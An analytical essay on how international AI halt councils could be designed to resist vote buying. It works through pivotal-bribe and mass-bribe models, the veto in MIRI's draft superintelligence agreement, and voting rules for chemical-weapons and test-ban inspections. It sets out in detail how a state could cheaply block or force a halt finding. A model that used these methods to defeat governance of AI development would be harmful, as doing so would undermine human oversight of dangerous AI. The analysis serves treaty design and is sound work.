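# Voting rules that make it costlier to buy votes against AI halt findings

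## How a vote on an AI halt could be bought

A halt finding is an official decision that an AI system has reached an agreed danger level, called the capability trigger. The finding obliges states to stop certain training. A treaty might set the trigger at an AI that can design a more capable successor without human help, or at one that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. No treaty yet provides for halt findings, but some proposed agreements on advanced AI would need them, and international bodies usually decide by a vote of their member states.

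The buyers and sellers of votes on halt findings are states. Vote buying here means changing a member's vote by a payment, favour or threat unrelated to the evidence, such as a loan, a trade concession or a warning that aid will stop. A state that changes its mind because a rival sent it convincing test results has not sold its vote. A buyer may want either a missed halt, in which the voting body rejects or cancels a finding although a system has reached the trigger, or a false halt, in which it makes or keeps a finding although no system has.

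Some limits on AI leave little to vote on. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on a "pause button" for AI, would block training runs above a set amount of computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also bases its limits on counts of arithmetic operations, under a coalition led by the United States and China. Disputes over such limits are about whether a training run's computation was measured correctly. Capability is harder to determine. Somebody has to interpret the test results, judge whether the testers drew out everything the model could do, and decide how much partial evidence is enough. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level appear, so somebody has to decide whether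 a system is above that level.

The states with the most to lose from a halt finding are those that host frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models. At present these are chiefly the United States and China. A halt would deprive them of revenue, investment and whatever military advantage they expect from the next model. Their allies may share their interest in avoiding a halt, because they buy the models, host the data centres or depend on the host state for protection. A state whose companies trail by a few months could be tempted to support a false halt. If the finding stops only training above the trigger, its companies could keep training up to that level while the leader is paused. A state with no AI industry could also gain from a false halt if it fears for its jobs or its security.

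### No international body can order a halt yet

Much of the pressure for a slowdown in 2026 came from inside the industry. A statement called "Pacing the Frontier", signed by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, appeared on 28 July. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that no company can credibly slow down alone, since it would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

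In September Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. At the end of the month President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino 2026) describes a voluntary text about internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) summarizes part of its terms as "police yourselves".

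Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in November. It proposes US legislation with risk assessments, outside testing and speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, but still rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the essay also disclosed a delay in Anthropic's own training. By 2 December, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) had reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

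These are appeals to governments, mostly to one. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and a Global Dialogue, where governments meet to talk. Neither can order anybody to stop. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped secure both, says the next chance to give them more power comes in 2027 or 2028. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

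The groundwork between those two governments is at an early stage. They have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and in late November Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still exploring how far each government could check the other's compliance. According to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), existing proposals either punish violations through sanctions and referral to the Security Council or give signatories keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any signatory can stop development by withholding its key. A council that votes on halt findings has been proposed but not created, so evidence about how it would behave has to come from economic theory and older institutions.

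### Votes that express a preference and votes that judge

The harm a bought vote does depends on the kind of decision being made. *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* (Eldar 2008) divides the decisions of international bodies into two types. In a preference-decision, each country may vote for whatever suits it. Eldar's main international example is the World Trade Organization, where nobody expects a government to put its trading partners' interests first. In a judgment-decision, countries have a duty to weigh the collective good, much as a judge must apply the law regardless of personal preference. Eldar places many decisions of the Security Council, the General Assembly and the International Whaling Commission in this group, but concedes that the distinction is partly one of degree.

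Selling a vote can make everyone involved better off when the vote is about preferences. For example, a state that hardly cares about a tariff can sell its vote to one that cares a great deal, so the result reflects how strongly each side feels. But when the vote is a judgment, selling it can lead to a worse decision that harms countries that had no part in the deal. According to Eldar, this danger is greatest when the buyer has a strong interest in the bad decision and the sellers have weak views or none.

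A vote on a halt finding is about a factual question, whether the system can do the specified thing, and the answer does not depend on anybody's interests. How strongly a host state wants the answer to be "no" is not evidence about the system. Most members of a large council would have no frontier developer of their own, so each would bear a small and uncertain part of the harm from a missed halt, while the buyer's gain would be large and immediate.

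Eldar nonetheless concludes that the evidence does not justify restricting vote trading, and part of the reasoning applies to AI. Governments often vote their own interests on judgment-decisions without any bribe, so a payment can also move them towards the better outcome. A "benevolent" buyer might pay a reluctant member to affirm a true halt finding, and a rule that makes every vote expensive hinders that buyer too. Showing that vote trading does harm also requires knowing what would have happened without it, which is usually guesswork. This is less of a problem for halt findings than for most of Eldar's cases, because later testing may show whether the system had reached the trigger.

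*International Vote Buying* (Lockwood 2013) found no general rule of international law that prohibits states from buying votes. The UN Charter does not mention the practice. A 1970 General Assembly declaration condemns economic coercion but does not bind states, and it is doubtful that it covers vote buying. The UN Convention against Corruption concerns individuals who enrich themselves, so paying a delegate personally is bribery but paying the delegate's national treasury is not. The duty of good faith does not prohibit vote buying either, because the International Court of Justice held in 1988 that the duty creates no obligation where none otherwise exists. An argument that vote buying is an abuse of rights would require agreement on what voting rights are for, and no prominent international court has ruled on such an argument.

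Lockwood observes that no group of states has ever formed to oppose vote buying, since rich states can use it and poor states earn from it. An AI treaty would therefore need its own ban, and its drafters could expect little enthusiasm from the future voters. Lockwood faults Eldar for judging vote buying only by its outcomes and leaving out fairness, the integrity of the institution and whether people regard its decisions as legitimate. Those concerns matter a good deal to a body that would have to tell a powerful state to stop a training run, because even a correct finding may be ignored if everyone believes someone paid for it.

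### A council of forty

Suppose a council of 40 states votes on a true finding that would trigger an AI halt. If no votes were bought, 30 members would affirm it and 10 would not, whether because they host a developer, rely on a state that does, or misread the evidence. The affirming threshold, the number of votes a finding needs to take effect, is two-thirds of all members, which rounds up to 27. A buyer could therefore block the halt by turning four of the 30 members who would affirm, leaving 26 votes. Turning only three would leave 27, and the finding would still pass.

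Under the two-thirds rule, a buyer can block a true finding if 14 members withhold their votes. Ten would do so unpaid, so the buyer has to buy only four. Eldar remarks in a footnote that a qualified majority, by making decisions harder to pass, can also make it easier for buyers to stop a decision they dislike. For a false finding, suppose instead that ten members would affirm it unpaid and 30 would not. A buyer who wants a false halt must then win over 17 more. The split of 30 to 10 is an assumption, and the price depends on it. If only 28 members would affirm a true finding, buying two votes is enough to block it.

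How the treaty counts abstentions matters almost as much as the fraction of votes it requires. Lockwood contrasts the UN General Assembly, where an important question needs two-thirds of the members "present and voting" and abstaining states are not counted, with the Security Council, where a resolution needs nine votes out of fifteen and abstaining withholds one of the nine just as voting against does. The 40-member council also requires a fixed number of votes, 27, so four abstentions defeat the finding. If it counted only members present and voting, ten abstentions would leave 20 votes to 10, which is exactly two-thirds, and the buyer would need an eleventh. Under either method, four members switching to "no" would be enough to defeat the finding.

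Abstentions are probably also easier to buy, because a government that abstains can say it wants more data instead of publicly denying what the inspectors found.

Buying four votes might not cost much. Eldar points out that a one-country, one-vote rule gives small states a full vote on matters they care little about. Lockwood cites reports that Iran gave the Solomon Islands $200,000 for General Assembly votes against Israel and that Russia gave Nauru $50 million to recognise two breakaway regions of Georgia. Researchers have also linked aid to seats on the Security Council, and the whaling commission has faced allegations of vote buying for years. Even many times these sums would be a minor expense for a state that hosts companies worth trillions of dollars.

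### Winning the vote and paying nothing

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2000) showed that a buyer who has to turn four members can sometimes do so for nothing, instead of paying four bribes. The buyer offers pivotal bribes, which are paid only if the recipient's vote is pivotal, meaning that changing it would have changed the outcome.

Three neighbours in Dal Bó's example own a green space together. A developer offers a very low price for it and plans to fill it with houses. Each neighbour would be worse off by the same amount, say 100, and the sale goes through if at least two of them vote yes. Without interference all three vote no. The developer then makes each neighbour the same promise: "If you vote yes together with exactly one other neighbour, I will pay you 101. Otherwise I will pay you nothing." Each neighbour faces these results:

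| How the other two vote | Result of voting no | Result of voting yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | 0 | 0 |
| One yes, one no | 0 | −100 + 101 = +1 |
| Both yes | −100 | −100 |

A neighbour's vote changes the outcome only when the other two split (the middle row), and there the promised payment more than covers the loss. Voting yes is never worse and sometimes better, so each neighbour votes yes and the sale passes by three votes to none. No single vote was pivotal, so the developer owes nothing, and each neighbour has lost 100. If one person had owned the land, the developer would have had to pay that person at least 100, so here it was cheaper to corrupt three voters than one.

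The buyer of a missed halt can do the same with the council of 40 by making the promise to five members. If all five refuse to affirm, the finding gets 25 votes, and any one of them could switch back without changing the result. None of the five is pivotal, so the buyer owes them nothing. If exactly four members refused, each would be pivotal and the buyer would owe all of them.

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007), the journal version, has one key condition, which is that the outsider must be able to reward decisive votes differently from others. The result also assumes a single buyer, and voters who believe the promises and care about the outcome and the money but not about how they themselves voted. It holds for a committee of any size under any rule short of unanimity. It is a theorem, and Dal Bó does not document a case of anyone using such a contract. The voters are also close to indifferent,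 since their choice changes nothing in two rows of the table. Three votes of no would still be a stable outcome, because no neighbour could gain by switching alone. The developer can remove that outcome by adding a trivial payment for votes that are not decisive.

Much of the paper relaxes these assumptions one at a time, and the price usually rises above zero without becoming prohibitive. Suppose the buyer can only say "I will pay you if you vote yes", perhaps because pivotal contracts are too complicated to explain quietly. The developer must then compensate two neighbours in full, which costs 200. In the council, the buyer must pay four members in full, as the obvious estimate suggested.

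Secret voting has about the same effect. A buyer who cannot see individual votes can pay only for the result, which costs just over 200 in the example. Secrecy stops the buyer from winning for free but does not prevent ordinary bribery. If the council publishes the tally, the buyer can tie payments to the number of yes votes. For committees of more than three, Dal Bó constructs a payment schedule of this kind that brings the cost back almost to zero. It would require every voter to know the whole schedule and reason through it without error, so it is a weak threat in practice.

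Even if voters disbelieve any set of offers that adds up to more than the developer stands to gain, the developer can still win for almost nothing, provided that its gain exceeds the combined losses of two neighbours. Looking rich therefore helps a buyer, whereas in normal bargaining it is a disadvantage. A state trying to protect its AI industry could easily appear to have a great deal at stake. Dal Bó justifies the assumption of credible promises by imagining a long-lived buyer that deals with one committee after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word, a description that fits large states.

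Voters who care about their own votes are a better protection. Suppose each neighbour loses a further 50 just by voting for the sale, out of conscience or because people will hold it against them. The developer now has to pay 50 to each of the three, 150 in all, even when no vote is decisive. If that personal loss is high enough, buying two votes at full price becomes cheaper. This is the case for public voting, which lets citizens punish a representative who votes for a bad project. But Dal Bó recommends secrecy where citizens are poorly informed or would punish the correct vote. A government whose voters work for an AI company might lose their support for affirming a true finding, and a public ballot would then help the buyer.

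Voters' promises to each other to stand firm have no effect unless the voters can enforce them, for instance with fines paid to one another. Changing the voting rule does more. Under Dal Bó's scheme, the committee first votes in secret on whether the project should need unanimous approval, which would force the buyer to win every vote. If any one member can demand unanimity, inefficient vote buying disappears, but every member can then veto the project.

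Dal Bó's unanimity remedy needs care when applied to a halt council. The developer wants the neighbours to vote yes, but a buyer who fears a halt wants council members to vote no. Requiring unanimity to affirm a finding would be the worst possible protection against a missed halt, because one refusal would block the finding. The equivalent remedy is to require unanimity to reject it.

Competition between buyers is the assumption most likely to fail in international politics. Eldar expects rival bidders to push the price of votes up to roughly their fair value. But the two richest potential buyers of votes on a halt are the two main host states, and they could be bidding on the same side if a finding would stop both.

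### Many small bribes instead of a few large ones

*Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2024) finds that votes are cheap to buy even when payment cannot depend on whether a vote was decisive. The buyer publicly offers a fixed sum for a vote, and the voters do not know how strongly the others object. Where several outcomes are stable, the model assumes the one in which the proposal is least likely to pass, an assumption that favors the voters.

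In the paper's opening example, three members vote on a proposal that they all dislike, and it passes if two vote for it. Each member's loss if it passes is known only to them and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the buyer approaches two members and the third votes against. Each of the two knows the proposal fails without their vote, so a member with a loss close to 1 will not accept much less than 1. To be certain of winning, the buyer must offer each of them 1, or 2 in all.

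If the buyer instead approaches all three members, a member's vote is decisive only if exactly one of the other two accepts. If members accept whenever their loss is below some cutoff v, the chance of that is 2v(1 − v). A member whose loss is exactly v compares the bribe with the expected loss from accepting, which is v times that chance, or 2v²(1 − v). This expression is largest when v is two-thirds, where it equals 8/27, about 0.30. Any higher bribe exceeds the expected loss at every cutoff, so all three accept. The buyer pays three bribes of just over 8/27, a total of about 0.89, which is less than half the cost of buying two votes.

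More generally, Louis-Sidois and Musolff find that the cheapest strategy is to bribe at least about 50 per cent more members than the buyer needs, or everyone if the committee is too small for that. Their formula also applies to the council of 40 if we assume that ten members refuse to affirm in any case and the other 30 have losses between 0 and 1, as in the example. Four bribes then cost 4 in total, five cost about 1.6, and offering a bribe to all 30 costs about 0.84, or less than 0.03 each. The exact figures depend on the assumed losses, and no buyer could make 30 public offers without other governments noticing. But the direction of the result is troubling, because members charge less when they believe their votes matter less.

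Eldar describes a similar process without the mathematics. When a powerful state combines inducements with threats, each vote it buys makes its victory look more likely, so the remaining members settle for less rather than be left with a worthless vote. Eldar developed this argument mainly for preference-decisions and found hardly any cases in which the process had produced a bad judgment-decision, though in principle it makes judgment-decisions cheaper to buy too.

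Enlarging the council is a poor defence on its own. Louis-Sidois and Musolff show that if the number of members and the number of votes needed grow in the same proportion, the buyer's cost grows by a smaller proportion. The number of members a buyer must win over is still the most practical measure of the price, because nobody can observe what each government would lose from a missed halt. But this measure assumes that members sell their votes at full value, and a clever buyer may pay far less.

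### Four tests for a voting rule

The cost of buying a missed halt depends on how many members a buyer must bribe to defeat a true finding, which is four in the council above, and on anything in the voting rule that affects the cost of bribing each one. Secret ballots, for example, leave the number at four but prevent the pivotal bribe.

To cause a false halt, a buyer must add enough members to carry an untrue finding, which is 17 in the same council. Lowering the affirming threshold by one vote means a buyer needs one more member to cause a missed halt and one fewer to cause a false halt.

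Legitimacy is the willingness of states and their publics to accept a finding as a judgment on the evidence. Lockwood notes that most legal systems require judges to give reasons, and that legislators vote in public so that constituents can hold them to account. A rule that hides votes from a buyer also hides them from citizens.

States must be willing to join and stay, which limits how strict the other three tests can be. Eldar points out that a powerful state can threaten to leave an institution that refuses it favourable decisions, and that weaker members give way because its departure would harm them most. A halt council without the United States or China would have little AI development to halt. Before signing, both would closely examine how much a false halt could harm them, and a rule that made it impossible to buy a missed halt by making it easy to buy a false one would probably keep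 them out.

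## A draft superintelligence agreement in which one member can undo a pause

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes an Executive Council that begins with two members, the host powers China and the United States. The governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published the draft in November 2025. MIRI wants governments to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until somebody knows how to build it safely, which could take decades.

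Most of the halt in this draft needs no vote. It bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ may go ahead under supervision, and smaller runs need no permission. The drafters would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict an AI's capabilities before training it. Judgement is therefore needed later, when a supervised run produces something alarming or somebody proposes to change the limits.

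A Coalition Technical Body, headed by a Director-General, makes that judgement first. If its monitoring of a supervised run indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe to continue. This power is the closest thing in the draft to a halt finding. But Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions and makes no exception for pauses, so either founder can cancel a pause alone. The article sets no deadline for a veto and does not require the member to give reasons. The Council's own decisions, including the budget and the approval of short-notice inspections, need consensus.

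If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately tighten the limits on computation, the size below which chip clusters escape monitoring, and the boundary of forbidden research. Such a change lapses after thirty days unless every Council member approves it. One member can therefore end an emergency change by not approving it, whereas ending a pause takes a veto. Inaction, like abstention, is probably cheaper to buy than a veto.

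Article III does not specify whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day. If this is allowed, a determined Director-General could renew an emergency limit every month, because recall requires both founders to agree. But reappointment after the first four-year term also requires both, so a Director-General who hopes for a second term has a reason not to try.

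### The cheapest member sets the price

Suppose each Council member has a lowest price at which it would veto a pause that it believes to be justified. A buyer needs only one veto, so if the members' prices are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, a missed halt costs min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ). Adding a member with a veto can lower this price but never raise it. If both founders would charge 100, the buyer pays 100. A third member that would charge 5 lowers the price to 5, while one that would charge 500 leaves it at 100.

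The draft allows the Council to grow. Its drafters expect that states with significant power, or specific leverage over AI development, may join, and they leave the choice to negotiation. Under the present wording, every new member would receive a veto. If Washington and Beijing both supported pausing a supervised run in a third country, and that country's government wanted the run to continue, it would now have to buy a veto from one of the two most powerful states in the world. With ten more members, it could instead offer a loan in exchange for a veto to whichever of the twelve needed the money most. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a Council that consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the two founders, which on this argument is the safer size.

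A buyer can also pay less than the cheapest member would charge. If two members are open to bribes, the buyer can use Dal Bó's pivotal bribe, promising to pay each of them only if that member casts the only veto. Both then veto, and the buyer owes nothing.

### Two founders with their own reasons to veto

In a Council of two, bribery is the lesser danger, because a founder that hosts the paused run may want to cancel the pause even if nobody pays it to.

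Barnett (2026), one of the agreement's four drafters, gives reasons to expect this in *The Closing Window*. Barnett argues that a catastrophically dangerous model would be highly capable, so states and companies would have strong incentives to develop it despite the risks. These incentives might be strongest for models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of a system that can do harm directly. Barnett also expects disagreement about how risky such a model would be to use. A founder could therefore veto a pause in good faith, or cite this disagreement to justify a veto made in bad faith.

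A founder's temptation to veto a pause depends on what the pause covers. If the technical body pauses a single American run, an American veto puts the United States ahead of China. If it pauses a class of runs in both countries, a veto by either founder lets both resume, so the vetoing founder gains no new advantage over the other. Self-interested vetoes are therefore less likely when a pause binds both countries, although a government confident of winning the race might still want to lift the pause.

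A mistaken veto would be hard to correct. Barnett points out that once a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove to other states that it has deleted every copy. The weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Testing might show that the pause was justified, but by then the dangerous system would exist and governments would have to police its use, which is much harder than policing its training.

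The other founder can retaliate. A supervised run needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it can start, so a founder whose rival has vetoed a pause can refuse to approve the rival's next run. Requiring both approvals favours caution because a developer must satisfy both governments. It also lets either government block a harmless run by the other, and so get a false halt at no cost.

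Under Article XII, a state with credible evidence that another is building superintelligence in breach of the agreement may respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military strikes. It does not need the Council's permission, although the Council reviews such actions. A veto is not itself a breach, so the state would have to argue that the run violated the ban. The technical body must also pass everything it learns to both founders, so neither could veto a pause in the hope that the other had not seen the evidence. The voting rule does little to deter a self-interested veto, so deterrence would have to come from the threat of sanctions or force.

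### Why the drafters accepted the veto

One reason is speed, since the technical body can act without first convening governments and the Council needs to step in only when a member objects. The MIRI draft also requires consent from as few governments as possible for changes, because its drafters expect AI to change quickly.

The other reason is that no such agreement would work without both powers. The drafters write that powerful states will join only if the terms fit their security and economic interests, and they want each founder to be confident that the other is complying while giving up as little of its own autonomy as possible. The veto helps because a government that fears a false halt knows that the technical body cannot pause its companies' training for long against its will.

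The consensus rule also makes the agreement hard to weaken. To raise the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations, a buyer has to win over every Council member, so each additional member adds to the cost. Here the veto protects the halt, because the halt stays in force when members disagree.

This protection weakens as algorithms improve. The drafters cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen threefold each year, and Barnett reports estimates of up to sixtyfold. At the lower rate, a training run at the ceiling two years into the agreement could match one that used nine times as many operations at the start. Keeping the permitted capability constant would require cutting the ceiling by two-thirds every year, and either founder could block each cut. The draft restricts research into better algorithms partly for this reason, so the veto does less damage if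 those restrictions hold.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) answers the worry about self-interest by arguing that shared fear can outweigh rivalry. It compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Britain and the Soviet Union, or the truce in which China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Two governments that saw superintelligence as a comparable threat would have little wish to veto a justified pause. But in a scenario the essay presents as plausible, one founder is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other has only enough doubt to hesitate. The veto would let the more hesitant founder overrule the other. The essay also notes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does, and a successful halt could make the threat look remote.

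### Fifteen members and no vetoes

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shares much of the MIRI draft's wording but uses ordinary voting. Five of its Council's fifteen seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the treaty's parties elect states to the other ten. Each member has one vote, and most decisions take a majority. The table compares what a buyer would need under each text, assuming that all fifteen members attend and vote.

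| Buyer's aim | Two founders, each with a veto | Fifteen members, no vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| Start a supervised run | Approval by both founders' inspectors | The agency's approval, or its silence for 30 days |
| Cancel a pause | One veto | Eight votes, if the general majority rule applies |
| End an emergency limit after 30 days | One member that withholds approval | Eight votes against |
| Get an exception above the ceiling | The Director-General's agreement and no veto | The Director-General's agreement and ten votes |

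The buyer would need to pay for only some of the eight votes. If ten members would approve an emergency limit and five would not, the buyer has to get three of the ten to switch, which leaves seven in favour and eight against.

A buyer could defeat the emergency limit more cheaply by using the attendance rule. A valid vote requires two-thirds of the Council, or ten members, to attend. If the five opponents stay away, the buyer needs only one more member to be absent. The Council then cannot vote, and the limit lapses on the thirtieth day without approval. The drafters could close this gap by keeping the limit in force until a valid vote rejects it. The rule on supervised runs has a similar weakness because a missed deadline counts as approval, though the agency can extend its review as often as it likes.

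Either way, cancelling a pause would usually cost a buyer more than persuading one member, though the buyer could also try to influence the elections for the ten rotating seats. In exchange for this protection, the two host powers would lose their vetoes, so eight other members could keep a mistaken pause in force against them. That makes the fifteen-member version harder for Washington and Beijing to accept, even though it might look fairer to everyone else.

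Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes a similar trade-off in a joint project to build human-level AI rather than halt it. Its author's preferred design is more feasible than a project led by the United Nations and less vulnerable to stalemate in the Security Council, but it is also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

### Proposals that leave more of the vote open

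Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that gives the power to pause AI development to an international network of AI safety institutes rather than a council of governments. These institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of developers and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If any one institute could order a pause, someone trying to prevent it would have to bribe them all, whereas bribing the most easily corrupted institute would be enough if a pause required unanimous agreement.

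The price of a vote would also depend on how clear the institutes' evidence is, because an ambiguous result gives a member that has sold its vote a respectable excuse. Scholefield and colleagues report that small changes to the wording of a test can significantly alter an AI system's score, and that a high score on biology questions does not prove that a model can help a novice make a weapon. They describe the researcher Righetti's suggestion to design tests that would leave policymakers in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a bioweapon. A vote against the result of such a trial would be harder to explain, and therefore more expensive to buy. Miotti and Wasil, whose work they also review, would instead make developers supply positive evidence of safety, so that an unclear result would count against the developer.

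An earlier treaty text, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, leaves the decision to later negotiations. It sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ operations and has the parties meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. A new agency would adjust the ceiling, but the parties would still have to negotiate its creation. The articles on the reviews and the agency contain no voting rule. The treaty also bans human-level AI regardless of computation, but it has no procedure for deciding when a system has reached that level. States must report suspected dangerous development to the Security Council, where a buyer could block action by buying the cheapest of the five vetoes.

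The question of who decides comes up again when a halt is due to end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke recommends a five-year limit on training, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The signatories would have to agree on those conditions, because Finke worries that the organisation alone might make them too lax or too strict. If unanimity looks unlikely, Finke suggests that agreement among a chosen subset of signatories could be enough, but does not specify how many or which ones. Finke also expects companies to put great effort into meeting the conditions, regardless of what the conditions were meant to achieve, and thinks others might spend money to keep the limits after they were no longer necessary.

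If the signatories cannot agree after five years, they may extend the limits for another two years or end the agreement. Finke does not say what happens if they cannot agree on that either. If the limits continued by default, a buyer that wanted them gone would have to win over every signatory, but if they expired by default, the buyer would need only one signatory to refuse an extension.

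## Inspection votes in the chemical weapons and nuclear test-ban treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 each have an Executive Council of member states, and each lets a state that suspects another of cheating request an international inspection of the site. Under the chemical weapons treaty, the inspection goes ahead unless enough Council members vote against it, which diplomats call a "red light" rule. Under the test-ban treaty, it goes ahead only if enough members vote for it, which they call a "green light" rule.

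An inspection only gathers facts, so approving one is a much smaller step than making a halt finding. But the voting problem is similar, because the accused state has a strong interest in preventing the inspection and most other members have little at stake.

### Stopping an inspection under each treaty

Under paragraph 17 of the chemical weapons convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the Council can stop an inspection within 12 hours of receiving the request for it if three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, vote to do so. It may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. Neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision, and the Council's deliberations must not delay the inspectors.

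Paragraph 46 of the test-ban treaty's Article IV gives the Council 96 hours to decide on an inspection request and requires at least 30 affirmative votes to approve it, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The Council has 51 members. The requesting and accused states may argue their cases but not vote.

A state that wants to prevent a test-ban inspection therefore needs 22 members to vote no, abstain or miss the meeting, which leaves at most 29 votes in favor. Preventing a chemical weapons inspection takes 31 votes against it. As Asada, an international lawyer, points out in *The challenge inspection system of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, written in about 2005, members that abstain or stay away in effect support the inspection.

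The table assumes that neither party to the dispute sits on the Council.

| | Chemical weapons convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 41 | 51 |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| An abstention or absence helps | the requesting state | the accused state |
| The accused state can prevent the inspection with | 31 votes against | 22 votes withheld |
| The requesting state can secure the inspection with | 11 votes withheld | 30 votes in favour |

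Suppose about two-thirds of each Council believes an inspection is justified, which is 35 of 51 members under the test-ban treaty and 28 of 41 under the chemical weapons convention. On the test-ban Council, the other 16 members would withhold their votes without being paid, so the accused state has to pay six more members to do the same. On the chemical weapons Council, the other 13 members would vote to stop the inspection without being paid, so the state has to pay 18 more to join them. It has to pay even more members if some of the 13 would rather stay silent than vote.

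Barring the requesting and accused states from voting makes each treaty's default outcome harder to overturn. If both sit on the test-ban Council, the inspection needs 30 of the remaining 49 votes, so 20 other members can block it. The requesting state loses a sure vote in favour, while the accused state loses nothing, because not voting has the same effect as voting against. If both sit on the chemical weapons Council, the accused state loses a sure vote against the inspection and has to find 31 among the remaining 39.

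Dal Bó's pivotal bribe can work under either threshold, but the chemical weapons rule makes it harder to arrange. The buyer would have to make 32 believable promises, one more than the votes it needs, within 12 hours. On the test-ban Council, 23 promises would be enough. The accused state would have about 90 hours to make them, since the Director-General, who heads the treaty's staff, must tell it of the request within six hours. A requesting state has more time under either treaty, because it decides when to file and can arrange its friends' support beforehand.

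### How negotiators reached the two rules

Cooper, a technical adviser to the British delegation, wrote in *Inspections on Request* (1990) that challenge inspections were originally conceived as a dramatic measure of last resort. By 1992 every delegation agreed that the chemical weapons convention needed such inspections but disagreed about the Council's role in them. The committee's chairman set out their positions in the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (1992) without naming the states that held them.

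Some delegations wanted inspectors to act on every request without the Council's involvement beforehand. One group wanted each inspection to need a two-thirds vote of the Council, while others thought only a consensus should be able to refuse a sovereign state's request. On a Council of 41, the two-thirds rule would have let 14 members block an inspection by withholding their votes, and the consensus rule would have let a single member prevent a refusal. The chairman's compromise let the Council refuse a request only by a three-quarters majority and on a short list of grounds, which is much nearer to the consensus rule. He argued that these limits protected the right to request an inspection, and that the possibility of refusal protected against clearly abusive requests.

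States that feared inspections won other concessions. Asada calculates that the accused state could have about five days between learning the location and admitting inspectors, and it may cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. The convention also avoids a formal vote on guilt. After an inspection, the Council reviews the report and "addresses" any concern about a violation. Some delegations had wanted a formal decision, but Asada reports that the United States strongly opposed letting the Council or the full membership determine whether a violation had occurred. Governments therefore accepted nearly automatic inspections partly because no verdict would automatically follow. A halt finding is itself a verdict, so the convention is weaker evidence that governments would accept the same default for halt findings.

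The test-ban negotiators argued until the last weeks of the talks over whether inspections should go ahead by default. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) reports that the United States, with the support of most Western delegations, wanted each inspection to proceed unless a majority of the Council voted against it. The United States feared that some short-lived traces of a nuclear explosion would disappear while governments argued. China, India, Pakistan, Russia, Israel and several non-aligned countries feared that rivals would use inspections to harass them or to spy on military sites, so they wanted each inspection to require approval by two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council.

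Iran and Australia each proposed a compromise that split an inspection into two phases. Iran's draft, with a Council of 65, allowed a brief first phase unless three-quarters of the members voted against it, which would have taken 49 votes. A longer and more intrusive second phase needed approval by two-thirds, or 44 votes, so 22 members could have blocked it by not voting.

Australia's draft used a French idea and based the rule for the first vote on the source of the evidence. If the request relied on data from the treaty's own monitoring stations, the inspection would go ahead unless two-thirds of the Council objected. If it relied only on a state's own intelligence, two-thirds would have to approve it. Poorer states had argued that they could not check evidence from satellites and intercepts that only a few countries possessed. The same complaint could arise if one government accused another's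 AI company based on secret intelligence, and a halt treaty could include the same voting rule to address it.

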